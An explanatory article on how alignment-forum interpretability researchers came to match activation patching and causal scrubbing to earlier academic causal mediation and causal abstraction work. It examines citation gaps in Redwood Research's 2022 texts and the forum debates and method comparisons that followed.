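# How alignment-forum interpretability researchers cite earlier work since their methods were matched to older causal research

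## Which causal methods overlapped, and who developed them?

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal components. A language model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts the next word of a text through many layers of arithmetic, and anyone who has the model's files can read every number in the calculation. Because the numbers alone explain little, researchers intervene by changing a value inside the network, then let the calculation continue and see how this affects the output.

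Two communities developed these methods. Academics in natural language processing (NLP) used causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction, which they drew from statistics and the theory of causation. Researchers who came to the subject out of concern about the safety of advanced AI used activation patching and, from 2022, causal scrubbing. They published mainly on the websites of AI laboratories and on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. In 2022 and 2023, these forum and lab researchers learned how closely their methods matched the academic ones. How that discovery affected the way they search for, read and cite earlier work depends partly on how much the methods share. The overlap is large and centres on one operation, putting a value that the network computed on one input into its run on another.

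### Activation patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how the smallest version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Suppose we score the model by taking its raw rating of "Mary" minus its raw rating of "John", and the score on this clean prompt is 3. Changing the giver produces a corrupted prompt, "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a drink to". The model now rates "John" higher, and the score drops to −1. Both scores are invented for illustration.

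Somewhere between the words and the score, the network registers who gave the drink. To find out where, the researcher runs the clean prompt and saves the output of one attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. She then runs the corrupted prompt, overwrites that head's output with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. Say the score comes out at 1. Then

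(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4,

and the head recovers half of the gap. Doing this for every head in turn gives a map of the ones that matter for the task. (Half for this head does not leave exactly half for the others, since components interact.)

Researchers can corrupt the prompt in several ways. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a variant they named causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes the procedure as three runs: a clean run; a corrupted run, in which random noise distorts the words naming the fact's subject; and a corrupted run with restoration, in which the researcher puts back the clean internal state at one word and one layer. Meng and colleagues then checked the locations they had found by editing the model.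 Their edits worked best in the middle layers at the last word-piece of the subject, the same location they had identified with causal tracing.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, is a finer version of ordinary patching. In ordinary patching, the head's new value reaches everything downstream. In path patching, the researcher sends it only along chosen connections, so that one later component receives the new value while the rest still receive the old one.

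Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note in *Causal Abstraction* that some authors also use "activation patching" for overwriting a component with zeros or an average. In the sense relevant to the overlap, the new value is always one that the network produced on a different input.

### Causal mediation analysis

Statisticians had met the same problem in medicine. In an example from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), a drug gives some patients a headache, the headache leads them to take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. The problem is to find how much of the drug's total effect passes through the aspirin. The direct effect is easier to isolate, because one can hold aspirin fixed and vary the drug. The indirect effect can't be isolated this way, because no fixed dose of aspirin will block the drug's direct effect on the disease. Pearl reports that indirect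 effects had therefore seemed to lack operational meaning.

His way out was to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as that patient would have taken with the drug. Whatever changes must then have come through the aspirin. Write Y(x, m) for the outcome when the treatment is x and the intermediate variable, or mediator, has the value m, and M(x) for the value the mediator takes by itself under treatment x. The natural indirect effect of going from x to x′ is

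Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x)),

which Pearl then averages over a population.

Now let x be the corrupted prompt, x′ the clean prompt, M the output of the attention head and Y the score. The first term, Y(x, M(x′)), is the score of the patched run, which uses the corrupted prompt but sets the head to its clean value. That score is 1. The second term, Y(x, M(x)), is the score of the corrupted run, which is −1. The natural indirect effect is therefore 1 − (−1) = 2. The total effect of changing the prompt is 3 − (−1) = 4, and the "half" from the patching example is 2/4. So activation patching computes the natural indirect effect, with at most a change of scale. If the researcher had copied the corrupted value into the clean run, she would have measured the natural indirect effect of the opposite change, from x′ to x, which in a nonlinear system can differ in size as well as in sign.

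A natural indirect effect is much harder to measure in patients than in networks. Nobody can observe how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment without treating that patient, and much of Pearl's paper concerns the assumptions under which one can still estimate that quantity. A programmer can run a network on both prompts from the same starting state, as often as needed, and can therefore carry out the swap and measure the effect without knowing the statistical work.

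Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied mediation analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treating single neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias. After "The nurse said that", the GPT-2 model in their worked example gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was about 13.1. To find the indirect effect through a neuron, they kept the nurse sentence and set the neuron to the value it takes on the man sentence. Their main measure is the proportional change in the ratio, whereas Pearl mostly uses a difference, but they repeated the analysis with other measures and found the results robust. The effects were concentrated. In GPT-2 small, on one of the test sets, intervening on 10 attention heads had as much effect as intervening on all 144.

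Path patching's counterpart in causal research is the path-specific effect, which Pearl also defined. It is the change in the outcome when a change in the input passes only along selected links of the causal graph and every other link keeps its old value.

### Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

An indirect effect measures the size of a component's contribution, but not what the component represents or how the network combines it with other components. Causal abstraction addresses these questions. It is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more detailed one, such as a neural network.

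Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) explain their method in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The network might work like a causal model with two intermediate variables, S, which holds x + y, and w, which holds z, and whose output is S + w. An alignment between the model and the network is a claim that S is stored at one location in the network, L1, and w at another, L2.

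The test is an interchange intervention. On the input (1, 2, 3), the causal model returns 6. If we set S to 9, its value on (4, 5, 6), and leave w at 3, the model returns 12. We then run the network on (1, 2, 3), but replace whatever is at L1 with what the network computes there on (4, 5, 6). If the network also returns 12, the guess has passed one test. If the network and model agree for every pair of inputs, both when we swap S at L1 and when we swap w at L2, the causal model is an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

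One agreement proves little, because a network that works differently can give the same answer. Suppose the network in this example stores y + z at L1. The swap puts 11 there, the network adds its own x of 1, and the answer is again 12. The version of the example on the Stanford AI Lab's blog uses (1, 3, 5) instead of (1, 2, 3). With that input, the causal model predicts 9 + 5 = 14 and this network would return 1 + 11 = 12, so the swap distinguishes them. In practice, researchers rarely get perfect agreement, so they report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network and the causal model give the same output.

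An interchange intervention and an activation patch do the same thing to a network. Causal abstraction adds a parallel intervention on a causal model, which gives a prediction to test the network against. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues treated mediation analysis as the special case of causal abstraction in which the causal model is a chain of three variables (input, mediator, output). They described path patching as a sequence of interchange interventions in which the result of each is used in the next.

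The interchange intervention is slightly older than its formal theory. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) defined it in a study of BERT, a language model from Google. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. "Dance" implies "move", but negation reverses the implication, so "not move" implies "not dance". The researchers wrote a short algorithm with one intermediate variable, the relation between the two words, which the algorithm reverses if the sentence contains "not". They then looked for that variable inside BERT. At the most promising of 36 locations, they made about 7 million swaps, one for every pair of examples in their data. BERT behaved exactly as the algorithm predicts within four subsets, the largest of which held 98 of the 2,678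 examples. That subset is far larger than chance would produce but still a small part of the data, although the search was quick and could have missed larger subsets. The researchers called the method "not yet formally grounded". The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues grounded it in a formal theory of abstraction that Beckers and Halpern, among others, had developed for causal models in general.

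Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in 2022, also starts from a guess about what a network computes. The researcher writes the guess as a small graph, matches parts of the network to its nodes, and works backwards from the output. Where a connection is irrelevant under the guess, she feeds in a value from a random input. Where it matters, she feeds in a value from another input on which the matching variable in the guess is the same. In the adding network, she can replace L1's contents on (1, 2, 3) with its contents on (0, 3, 8), because x + y is 3 both times, and the output should stay at 6. She does this recursively, computing each replacement value from further swaps among the components that feed it, back to the network's inputs, until she has intervened on every connection. If the guess is right, the swaps should not harm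 the network's performance, so she judges the guess by how much of the original performance survives. Geiger and colleagues describe the individual swaps as interchange interventions, though the two methods differ on technical points in how they use the results.

### The order of publication

| Date | Authors | What they published |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Robins and Greenland | A counterfactual analysis of direct and indirect effects, in the journal *Epidemiology* |
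| 2001 | Pearl | The formula for the natural indirect effect, and path-specific effects |
| April 2020 | Vig and colleagues | Mediation analysis of neurons and attention heads in language models |
| April 2020 | Geiger and colleagues | The interchange intervention, on BERT |
| June 2021 | Geiger and colleagues | Interchange interventions as tests of causal abstraction |
| February 2022 | Meng and colleagues | Causal tracing of facts in GPT models |
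| November 2022 | Wang and colleagues | Path patching, on GPT-2 small |
| 2022 | Chan and colleagues | Causal scrubbing |

Whether these methods were first applied to neural networks in 2020 depends on which interventions one counts. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of causal work on networks, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) describe interventions on internal values from 2017 and 2018. For example, Giulianelli and colleagues altered a network's activations using a probe, a small classifier trained to read information out of them, and other researchers forced single neurons on or off. In those experiments, the researchers chose or calculated the new values themselves. For patching in the narrower sense, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, name the two 2020 papers as the first applications to neural networks.

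NLP researchers had relied heavily on probes, but a probe can find information in a network that the network never uses. Vig and colleagues, in the gender-bias study, and Geiger, Richardson and Potts, in the BERT study, both gave this as a reason to intervene on networks. The BERT study also discusses the gender-bias study among its related work.

### The two communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe give the fullest account of who these people were. They count their own earlier papers on the NLP side, so they write from one of the two camps, though they thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, leading figures in the other, for discussing the history with them. They sort researchers by professional network and background. Sorting by method would work poorly, since both communities studied neurons, attention heads and the geometry of internal representations.

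The NLP interpretability community formed within academic NLP. By 2016 its members were publishing analyses of how neural networks handle linguistic structure. People who joined were typically NLP researchers who wanted to know how the new models worked, especially after the transformer, the design behind GPT-2 and BERT, came to dominate the field's standard tasks. In 2018 the community founded a workshop, BlackboxNLP, which quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly body. The BERT study of 2020 appeared at BlackboxNLP. That same year, the ACL gave interpretability a track at its main conference.

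The community called mechanistic interpretability began in computer vision. Olah coined the term, and it became public with the Circuits thread, a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021 about networks that classify images. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, then the dominant kind of interpretability in vision, which highlight the pixels that influence a classifier. The programme was new in vision, but several of the researchers moved to Anthropic, another AI company, and in 2021 turned to language models, where an established community was already pursuing similar aims.

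The newcomers who followed them often came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. Many had come to believe that advanced AI threatens human survival and that understanding it better could reduce the danger. From 2021, the training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) became a main point of entry. Until mid-2023, most of their work appeared on blogs and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe. The newcomers seldom posted papers to preprint servers or sent them to academic venues. Some avoided doing so on principle because they feared that publication would speed up dangerous capabilities, while others in the same circles argued for more contact with academics.

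The two groups could therefore work for years without seeing much of each other's research. Many NLP researchers did not know the forum community existed, because it had developed outside the places where they looked for research. The forum researchers may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. The habits of the wider machine learning field also contributed to the separation. Saphra counted papers at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's largest, and found that more than three times as many mentioned the leading computer vision conference as mentioned any ACL conference.

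The separation was never complete. The 2021 paper on causal abstraction appeared at NeurIPS, a general machine learning conference, where readers with no ties to the ACL could have come across it. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, co-wrote both the 2020 mediation study and the 2022 causal tracing paper.

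## What did forum and lab researchers cite in 2022?

By late 2022 at least one group of forum and lab researchers knew of the academic causal work. Path patching and causal scrubbing both originated at Redwood Research, which published a text on each. *Interpretability in the Wild*, the path patching text, appeared as a preprint on 1 November and studies how GPT-2 comes to prefer "Mary" to "John". It cites both Vig and Geiger. *Causal Scrubbing*, posted on the Alignment Forum on 3 December, cites neither.

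### Two Redwood texts, a month apart

Wang and colleagues cite the 2021 causal abstraction paper by Geiger and colleagues once, in a list of four examples of mechanistic interpretability. They cite the gender-bias study by Vig and colleagues twice. One citation is a passing reference to work that finds and fixes model errors. In the other, they introduce path patching as a generalisation of the way Vig and colleagues had applied causal mediation analysis to language models. Their paper has no related-work section, so these citations are scattered through the running text.

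The credit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues designed path patching to separate a component's direct effect from the indirect effect that other attention heads mediate, which are terms from mediation analysis. They do not cite Pearl, whose path-specific effect is the nearest equivalent. They also do not cite anyone for ordinary activation patching, although Vig and colleagues had already used it on the same family of models.

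An appendix to the paper comes closer still to the academic work. Wang and colleagues had found four heads that steer the model away from the repeated name, and they wanted to know what those heads pass on. It could be which name was repeated (they call this the token signal) or where that name first stood in the sentence (the position signal). They built sentences in which one signal or both were scrambled or reversed, and copied the four heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run. The score, normally 3.55, fell to 1.77 when they reversed the token signal alone, to −0.99 when they reversed the position signal alone, and to −3.16 when they reversed both. A simple formula fits the results with an average error of 7% of the normal score:

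score ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token,

where each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and the token variable is 0 for a random name.

The experiment in the appendix is very nearly one in causal abstraction, though the appendix doesn't cite Geiger. The researchers named two high-level variables, claimed that a particular set of heads carries them, and swapped in values from other inputs to see whether the output changed accordingly. The main difference is that they fitted the formula afterwards, whereas Geiger and colleagues wrote down the causal model first and tested the network against its predictions.

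The related-work section of the causal scrubbing post has three headings. Under "ablations", meaning experiments that remove or overwrite part of a network, Redwood Research discusses a study by Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum of a network that learned modular addition, Anthropic's paper on induction heads (attention heads that continue a repeated sequence), and work by Wang and colleagues. The second heading is causal tracing, the method of Meng and colleagues. Under the third, "heuristic explanations", Redwood credits the Alignment Research Center (ARC), another safety organisation, with the idea that an explanation of a network is an argument which later arguments may overturn. Redwood mentions neither Vig nor Geiger in the post, its footnotes or its long technical supplement, *Causal scrubbing: Appendix* (2022).

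The omission was already there in an earlier draft, so last-minute trimming for the forum doesn't explain it. That draft, *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, has the same three headings and invites applications to a Redwood programme by 8 November. In it they credit ARC's work, which they describe as unpublished and so could have learned of only through personal contact, but they don't mention a NeurIPS paper on much the same problem as theirs. They returned to the section before December to rewrite part of the comparison with causal tracing, but added no earlier causal work.

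In the draft, Chan and colleagues write that a hypothesis permits many "interchanges", but the forum post has "activation replacements" instead. Geiger and colleagues use "interchange" for the same swap. It is also an ordinary English word, so its use in the draft doesn't show that anyone at Redwood had been reading about interchange interventions.

The people behind the two texts overlapped heavily:

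| Person | *Interpretability in the Wild* | Causal scrubbing post |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris | Author | Author |
| Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien | Authors | Thanked for work that "strongly inspired" the method |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Author | Thanked for feedback |
| Lawrence Chan, Ryan Greenblatt, Nate Thomas | Thanked for feedback | Authors |
| Neel Nanda, Stephen Casper | Thanked for feedback | Thanked for feedback |

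The post names all five of the paper's authors, and the paper names four of the post's eight. Casper had also co-written a broad survey of interpretability research, which Wang and colleagues cite.

### What the missing citations would have changed

A missing citation matters more when researchers claim novelty on the same point. Redwood Research lists a formal notion of an interpretability hypothesis as its first contribution. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a second graph that interprets it, and a correspondence between the two. These three parts match, one for one, the network, causal model and alignment that Geiger and colleagues had used in 2021, though the two methods use them somewhat differently.

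The post opens with the complaint that researchers in mechanistic interpretability had "generally relied on ad-hoc methods" to judge their explanations. Whether that is fair depends on whose research counts as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish technical uses of "mechanistic", the narrowest of which requires a causal claim, from a cultural use that refers to a movement. Geiger's paper meets the technical definition, and Wang and colleagues had listed it as mechanistic interpretability a month before the post, in a paper that Shlegeris also co-wrote. The complaint fits Geiger's paper poorly, because that paper offered a general test with a defined measure of success. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, but the post doesn't mention any.

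The post also argues at length against replacing a component's value with zeros or its average, and in favour of using its value on another, randomly chosen input. The appendix imagines a model with three modules that normally uses the first two, but brings in the third when the second outputs zeros. Overwriting the second module with zeros therefore makes it look irrelevant, because the third takes over. Giving it a value from another input makes the model perform much worse, which shows that the second module mattered. This is a good argument, but the post presents the choice as a departure from standard practice and from the noise used in causal tracing, when the two 2020 studies had already made the same choice.

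Much of causal scrubbing would probably still be new if the post had included these citations. In a later review on the forum, a co-author said the core contribution was a single number for the whole explanation, which the method gets by making every permitted swap at the same time. That claim is narrower than the one in the post and easier to defend against the earlier literature.

### The history that newcomers learned

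Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) was intended as a canonical source for the field's concepts, which newcomers could read from the top or consult term by term. It credits activation patching to Meng and colleagues, which dates the method to February 2022, almost two years after the first papers to use it on language models. The credit is also slightly inaccurate on substance, because swapping values between two ordinary prompts is closer to what Vig and colleagues did than to Meng and colleagues' causal tracing, which uses noise.

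Nanda had commented on the paper by Wang and colleagues, which traces path patching to the correct earlier work, so the attribution can't be explained by a lack of contact with people who knew the right source. Unlike a related-work section, a glossary entry is meant to point beginners to a useful source, and the best introduction to a method is often not the first paper about it. But beginners then copy the reference as if it identified the first paper.

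The glossary also shows where forum researchers expected to find answers. Nanda suggests searching the web or the Alignment Forum for terms he doesn't cover. Elsewhere he remarks that it is unclear what it means for a few components to "determine" a behaviour, since almost every part of a model contributes something, and refers readers to causal scrubbing for an attempt to make the idea precise. He doesn't cite mediation analysis there, though it would have been an obvious second reference. He does, however, recommend two well-known academic essays on what interpretability is for.

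### Ignorance, or a forum that did not ask?

At least some of the eight people who wrote the causal scrubbing post probably knew of the academic literature. Shlegeris had co-authored a paper that cites Vig and Geiger, and three of the others had given feedback on it. The group also knew some of the mathematics of causal graphs. A proof in the post's appendix relies on d-separation, a rule from Pearl's work for reading off a graph which variables are independent of each other, though many people in machine learning know that rule without having encountered mediation analysis. Any one author may still have been unaware of the literature, since co-authors do not read every entry in a bibliography and a reviewer of a draft may look only at the experiments.

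The other explanation is that they knew part of the literature but were writing for a forum where posts were not expected to cite it. *Interpretability in the Wild* provides some support for this, because it has a companion post on the Alignment Forum. The post explains and recommends activation patching and path patching without naming Vig or Geiger. The paper and its companion post share a method and principal authors, so comparing them is cleaner than comparing the paper with the causal scrubbing post. This is still limited evidence, because a companion post can leave the references to its paper, and this one directs readers there.

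The causal scrubbing post had no accompanying paper, so any references had to appear in the post itself. It has a related-work section, a careful comparison with an academic method, and a ready-made citation for the post, so there was room to include two more names.

Anthropic's practice also counts against blaming the format. Its researchers published their work on language models as web articles, outside the usual conferences, and their first, in 2021, has a related-work section longer than many conference papers allow. They discuss the earlier circuits research on vision models, a LessWrong user's method for reading a model's intermediate predictions, academic studies of attention heads, and the academic dispute over whether attention explains a model's output. They say they cannot do justice to the large literature on BERT and recommend a survey. They also say that other people probably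 already knew the mathematical observations for which they had found no source. Causal mediation has no heading of its own, but this is weak evidence of neglect, because their ablations removed parts of a computation or reused values saved from the same input and did not carry values over from a different prompt. The acknowledgements name Shlegeris and Thomas, so at least two of the causal scrubbing authors had seen a forum-adjacent group write a long related-work section.

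A web article or forum post has no referee who can insist on citations, so researchers writing for a conference have a reason to cite widely that forum authors do not. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, accepted *Interpretability in the Wild* for 2023. But the paper and the post have one author in common and make different kinds of contribution, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the venue. Nor can they show how often forum and lab researchers in general cited earlier work. They do show that some people at Redwood could name both academic lines of work by the start of November 2022.

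The two texts differ less than they first appear to, because researchers can cite a line of work without seeing that it matches their own. Wang and colleagues made one substantive connection, between path patching and mediation analysis. Causal scrubbing needed a different connection, to causal abstraction, which Wang and colleagues cited only in a list, even though their own appendix contained an experiment of the same type. The causal scrubbing researchers could have left Geiger out without forgetting or suppressing anything. Most likely, some of them knew his paper existed but none had realized that it dealt with their problem. Neither text records when any of them first read it, and their replies to the forum readers who later brought it up are better evidence on that point.

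## How was the overlap noticed, and how did the authors respond?

Redwood Research's causal scrubbing post did not cite recent work from the Stanford AI Lab, but a reader linked to that work in the comments and said the method seemed very similar. Another commenter replied that causal scrubbing was "a pretty different algorithm", though obviously aimed at a related problem. Neither commenter went into detail.

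Erik Jenner noticed the overlap while developing a third method for checking explanations of networks. He had begun to suspect that his method closely resembled the other two, so he wanted to find out how they differed. He thought the Stanford and Redwood methods had much more in common than the problem they addressed, because both turned an explanation into a graph and tested its predictions by swapping activations. He found four differences, which he called "differences in implementation of fundamentally the same idea", and asked to be told if he had misunderstood anything.

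| Point of difference | Stanford work | Causal scrubbing | How the point fared |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the explanation outputs | The same kind of output as the network | Can be something simpler | Jenner thought one extra step at the end of the network would remove it |
| How to score an imperfect explanation | Size of the largest set of inputs on which it holds perfectly | Average performance after the swaps | Jenner later thought the scores still differed |
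| Which swaps to make | Any, including swaps that should change the output | Only swaps that should leave the output alone | Jenner later thought it mattered more than he had said |
| How many swaps at once | One | All that the explanation permits | Gone by January 2023 |

The list soon needed correcting, partly because the Stanford method was changing. Another commenter pointed out that a January 2023 paper from Geiger's group had removed all but one of the four differences, the one about which swaps to make. That paper was an early version of the journal article by Geiger (2025) and his co-authors. Jenner mostly agreed, but he now thought the remaining difference was larger than he had first said. He had described Redwood's swaps as a subset of Stanford's, then realized that causal scrubbing also made some swaps that the Stanford method could not. He later added a note above his comment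 saying that he stood by its main points but that the list "isn't quite right".

### Casper's charge and the replies to it

On 16 February 2023 Stephen Casper, who had given Redwood feedback on both of its 2022 texts, extended the complaint to safety researchers' interpretability work in general. In a forum post about blind spots in that work, he accused the researchers of reinventing, renaming and repeating what outsiders had already done. He described a small community, held together by personal relationships and the Alignment Forum, in which people often advised newcomers not to read much. In a survey of interpretability he had co-written, only 4 of the 21 subsections consisted in significant part of work from that community.

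Casper drew his main examples from other topics, such as superposition (networks packing several concepts into the same neurons) and trojans (hidden triggers planted in a network). He called Redwood's causal scrubbing an exciting way to test a hypothesis about a network and did not accuse Redwood of reinventing anything with it, but he worried about where the hypotheses would come from. Some people had been finding them by removing every part of a network that they could without hurting performance. Casper objected that this is only a form of compression. Ramanujan and colleagues had shown in 2020 that one can take a network with random, untrained weights, delete the weights that harm performance on some task, and get a smaller network that does the task. Nobody would say that the random network had been doing the task all along, so a piece of a trained network that can do a task by itself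 does not necessarily do that task inside the whole network.

Casper did not mention Geiger in that discussion, and once again a reader brought him up. The reader, who worked on a different part of AI safety, praised Casper's post and quoted from *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a Stanford AI Lab blog post in which Geiger's group presents causal abstraction as a toolkit for explaining AI models. The quoted passage lists five of the group's papers from 2020 to 2022, so Casper had left out a whole research programme. The reader had not looked closely, but suspected another case of "duplicated effort / rediscovery".

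One of the causal scrubbing authors replied that the team had been quite familiar with Geiger's work before writing the post and thought it was different in important ways, but had forgotten to cite it. The author hoped a forthcoming paper would correct the omission, and the reader was glad to hear it.

This reply is the best evidence on why the citation was missing. It indicates that the team had already connected Geiger's work with their own and judged the difference to be important. An important difference is normally a reason to discuss a paper, and the post does explain how its method differs from causal tracing. The author did not offer the difference as an excuse, and said only that they forgot. He or she was speaking from memory for a team of eight, so some of the others may have known less. Redwood Research could have corrected the forum post at any time, but a copy that lists links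 from as late as January 2026 still mentions Geiger only in the comments.

Other readers objected to Casper's premise. One voted strongly against the post, arguing that reinvention can be useful because people do not see every consequence of what they know, and a new framing can work as a shortcut. This reader added that working a result out again teaches people how to produce such results, which looking it up does not. Casper, replying as scasper, accepted that reframing is sometimes productive but denied that it is "robustly good", and he saw no benefit in the cases he had described. He had found the differences in terminology confusing and limiting in his own work.

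A second reader thought parts of the post were far too strongly worded, particularly where Casper treats the search for mechanisms in a network as a renamed version of program synthesis, the field that studies how to generate programs automatically. A third, who made the most useful objection, argued that groups within one field often use different names for the same thing, that someone in academia will always complain that a favourite paper wasn't cited, and that with hindsight one can find a precedent for almost anything. To show that isolation had done harm, this reader said, Casper needed cases in which someone claimed as new a result already in a particular earlier paper, or in which separate vocabularies had caused avoidable confusion. Casper replied that he was less concerned about missing citations than about the earlier work on superposition, which he said had started a line of research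 that caused confusion and duplicated effort.

Causal scrubbing is fairly close to the kind of case the third reader wanted, because Redwood had claimed its formal notion of a hypothesis as a contribution. But nobody in the discussion compared that notion with Geiger's, so nobody could tell how much Redwood had duplicated.

### The comparison of June 2023

Jenner made that comparison in a forum post of 8 June 2023, written with Adrià Garriga-Alonso and Egor Zverev. Garriga-Alonso was one of the eight causal scrubbing authors, who had written their post without Geiger, and he now helped explain Geiger's method at length. People from both groups were by then discussing the overlap directly, and the three thanked Geiger and Lawrence Chan, the first author of the causal scrubbing post, for discussions and feedback.

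They found that the methods are closely related but not equivalent, since each accepts some explanations that another rejects. Their most instructive example is a network that takes a number and returns "true" if it is between 5 and 10. Five identical components, A to E, each do the whole check, and the network returns the majority answer.

Now take a false explanation of this network. According to it, A and B check only that the number is at least 5, C and D check only that it is at most 10, and E checks both. The output is "true" when at least four of the five are true. On ordinary inputs this explanation always gives the right answer:

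| Input | A and B (at least 5?) | C and D (at most 10?) | E (both?) | How many are true | Explanation's output | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | 2 | false | false |
| 7 | true | true | true | 5 | true | true |
| 18 | true | false | false | 2 | false | false |

Interchange interventions that change one component at a time cannot reveal the error. Each swap changes the explanation's count by at most one, from 5 to 4 or from 2 to 3, and neither change crosses the threshold of four. In the network, changing one of the five components cannot overturn a unanimous majority. Because neither output changes, the explanation and the network agree on every swap, and the early Stanford method gives a false explanation a perfect score.

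Causal scrubbing catches it. Suppose the input is 7. According to the explanation, all that matters about A is whether the number is at least 5, so the researcher may replace A's value with its value on 18. But the real component A checks both limits and is false on 18. With 1, 7 and 18 as the only inputs, A and B are therefore each true half of the time after the swaps. The same goes for C and D, whose values may come from 7 or from 1. E can only come from 7 and stays true. For a majority, at least two of the other four must be true, and the chance of that is

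(6 + 4 + 1) / 16 = 11/16.

The network should always answer "true" on 7, but now does so in 11 of 16 cases. It still answers "false" on 1 and 18. Averaged over the three inputs, the share of "true" answers falls from 1/3 to 11/48, which shows that the explanation is wrong.

The later Stanford method, which allows several swaps at once, also detects the error. If the network runs on 1 but A and B both take their values from 18, the explanation's count rises from 2 to 4, so it predicts "true", while all five components in the network are still false. In this example, causal scrubbing disagreed with the Stanford method as it stood before January 2023, and allowing simultaneous swaps removed the disagreement.

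Other disagreements remained. Causal scrubbing gives a perfect score to an explanation that explains nothing, one with a node for every component of the network, where each node stores whatever it receives. The method allows swaps only between inputs that give the explanation's nodes the same values. These nodes hold the entire input, so no two different inputs match, the researcher makes no swaps, and performance stays at 100%. The Stanford method rejects the same explanation because it compares outputs. Given the input 7, the network returns "true", while the explanation returns 7. A commenter on the comparison, who knew causal scrubbing well, did not consider the restriction on swaps fundamental to the method, and thought some of the listed differences existed only because nobody had yet written up the extension.

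Causal scrubbing is also more lenient about errors because it compares the network's average performance before and after the swaps. If the swaps raised the score from 1 to 3 on one input and lowered it from 3 to 1 on another, the average would stay at 2 although both scores were wrong. The Stanford researchers score each input separately, so errors cannot cancel out.

Jenner's own method checks each step of the computation separately instead of following a swap through to the output. If a network contains two copies of the same circuit and averages their results, his method will often accept an explanation that mentions only one copy. The other two methods reject it because they test whether the unmentioned copy affects the output, and it does. But his method rejects explanations that include made-up parts with no effect on the output, which methods that look only at the output can miss.

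### Copying the shared parts of the graph

The difference Jenner at first overlooked comes from a step called treeification. Suppose an early component takes the input, a late component takes both the input and the early component's result, and the output depends on both components. There are then three routes from input to output: through the early component alone, through the late component alone, and through the early component and then the late one.

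With ordinary swaps, the output can mix at most two inputs. If the researcher sets the early component to its value on one input and the late component to its value on another, nothing else reaches the output. If she leaves the late component alone, it combines the original input with the early component's new value, which comes from a second input.

Treeification splits the early component into two copies, one that feeds the output directly and one that feeds only the late component. Each of the three routes now has its own starting point, so the researcher can give each a different input. She can now test, for example, whether the early component's result matters for the late component but makes no difference where it feeds the output directly.

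The mixtures can get large. Redwood Research tested a small model that decides whether a string of parentheses balances, and testing the most detailed explanation of it combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run. Of these, 42 went to one attention head, which received a separate input for each position in the string. Redwood reported that performance fell to 72% of the original when it tested all three of its claims about the model together, compared with 84% and 88% when it tested them in pairs. The method can also require a lot of computation, because the number of routes through a graph can grow exponentially with its size. For example, ten successive layers with two interchangeable components each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes.

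Jenner and his co-authors called treeification the one respect in which causal scrubbing is stricter than all the alternatives. The commenter who knew the method well preferred to call it more expressive, since it lets researchers make claims about individual routes that they can't make with the untreeified graph. Both descriptions seem right, because more precise claims can also fail more precise tests.

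The idea has a precedent in mediation analysis, the other academic line of work. Pearl's path-specific effects can also require a component to take two values at once, one for each kind of route it lies on. Jenner and his co-authors did not discuss mediation analysis. Neither did the readers who raised the Stanford work under the two earlier posts, who had noticed only the overlap with causal abstraction.

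### Was it a rediscovery?

By 2021 Geiger had published the core that the two methods share. Redwood added treeification and made all the permitted swaps at the same time, neither of which was part of the 2021 method. This account is more exact than either "fundamentally the same idea" or "a pretty different algorithm". Jenner regarded the particular algorithms as largely historical accidents whose parts one could recombine, and he expected them to give similar results in practice. That expectation is a guess. The counterexamples prove that the methods can disagree, but they are small cases built for the purpose, and the comparison includes no experiment on how often the methods disagree about real networks.

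"Rediscovery" is probably a fair word for the shared core. Jenner and his co-authors, including Garriga-Alonso, wrote that researchers in the different lines of work had developed similar answers mostly independently. The author who replied under Casper's post said that the team knew Geiger's work before they wrote their own post, which leaves open whether they knew it before they designed the method. But the word is misleading about the team's post itself. By December 2022 they knew about the closely related Stanford work and published without mentioning it, a problem that more searching would not have fixed.

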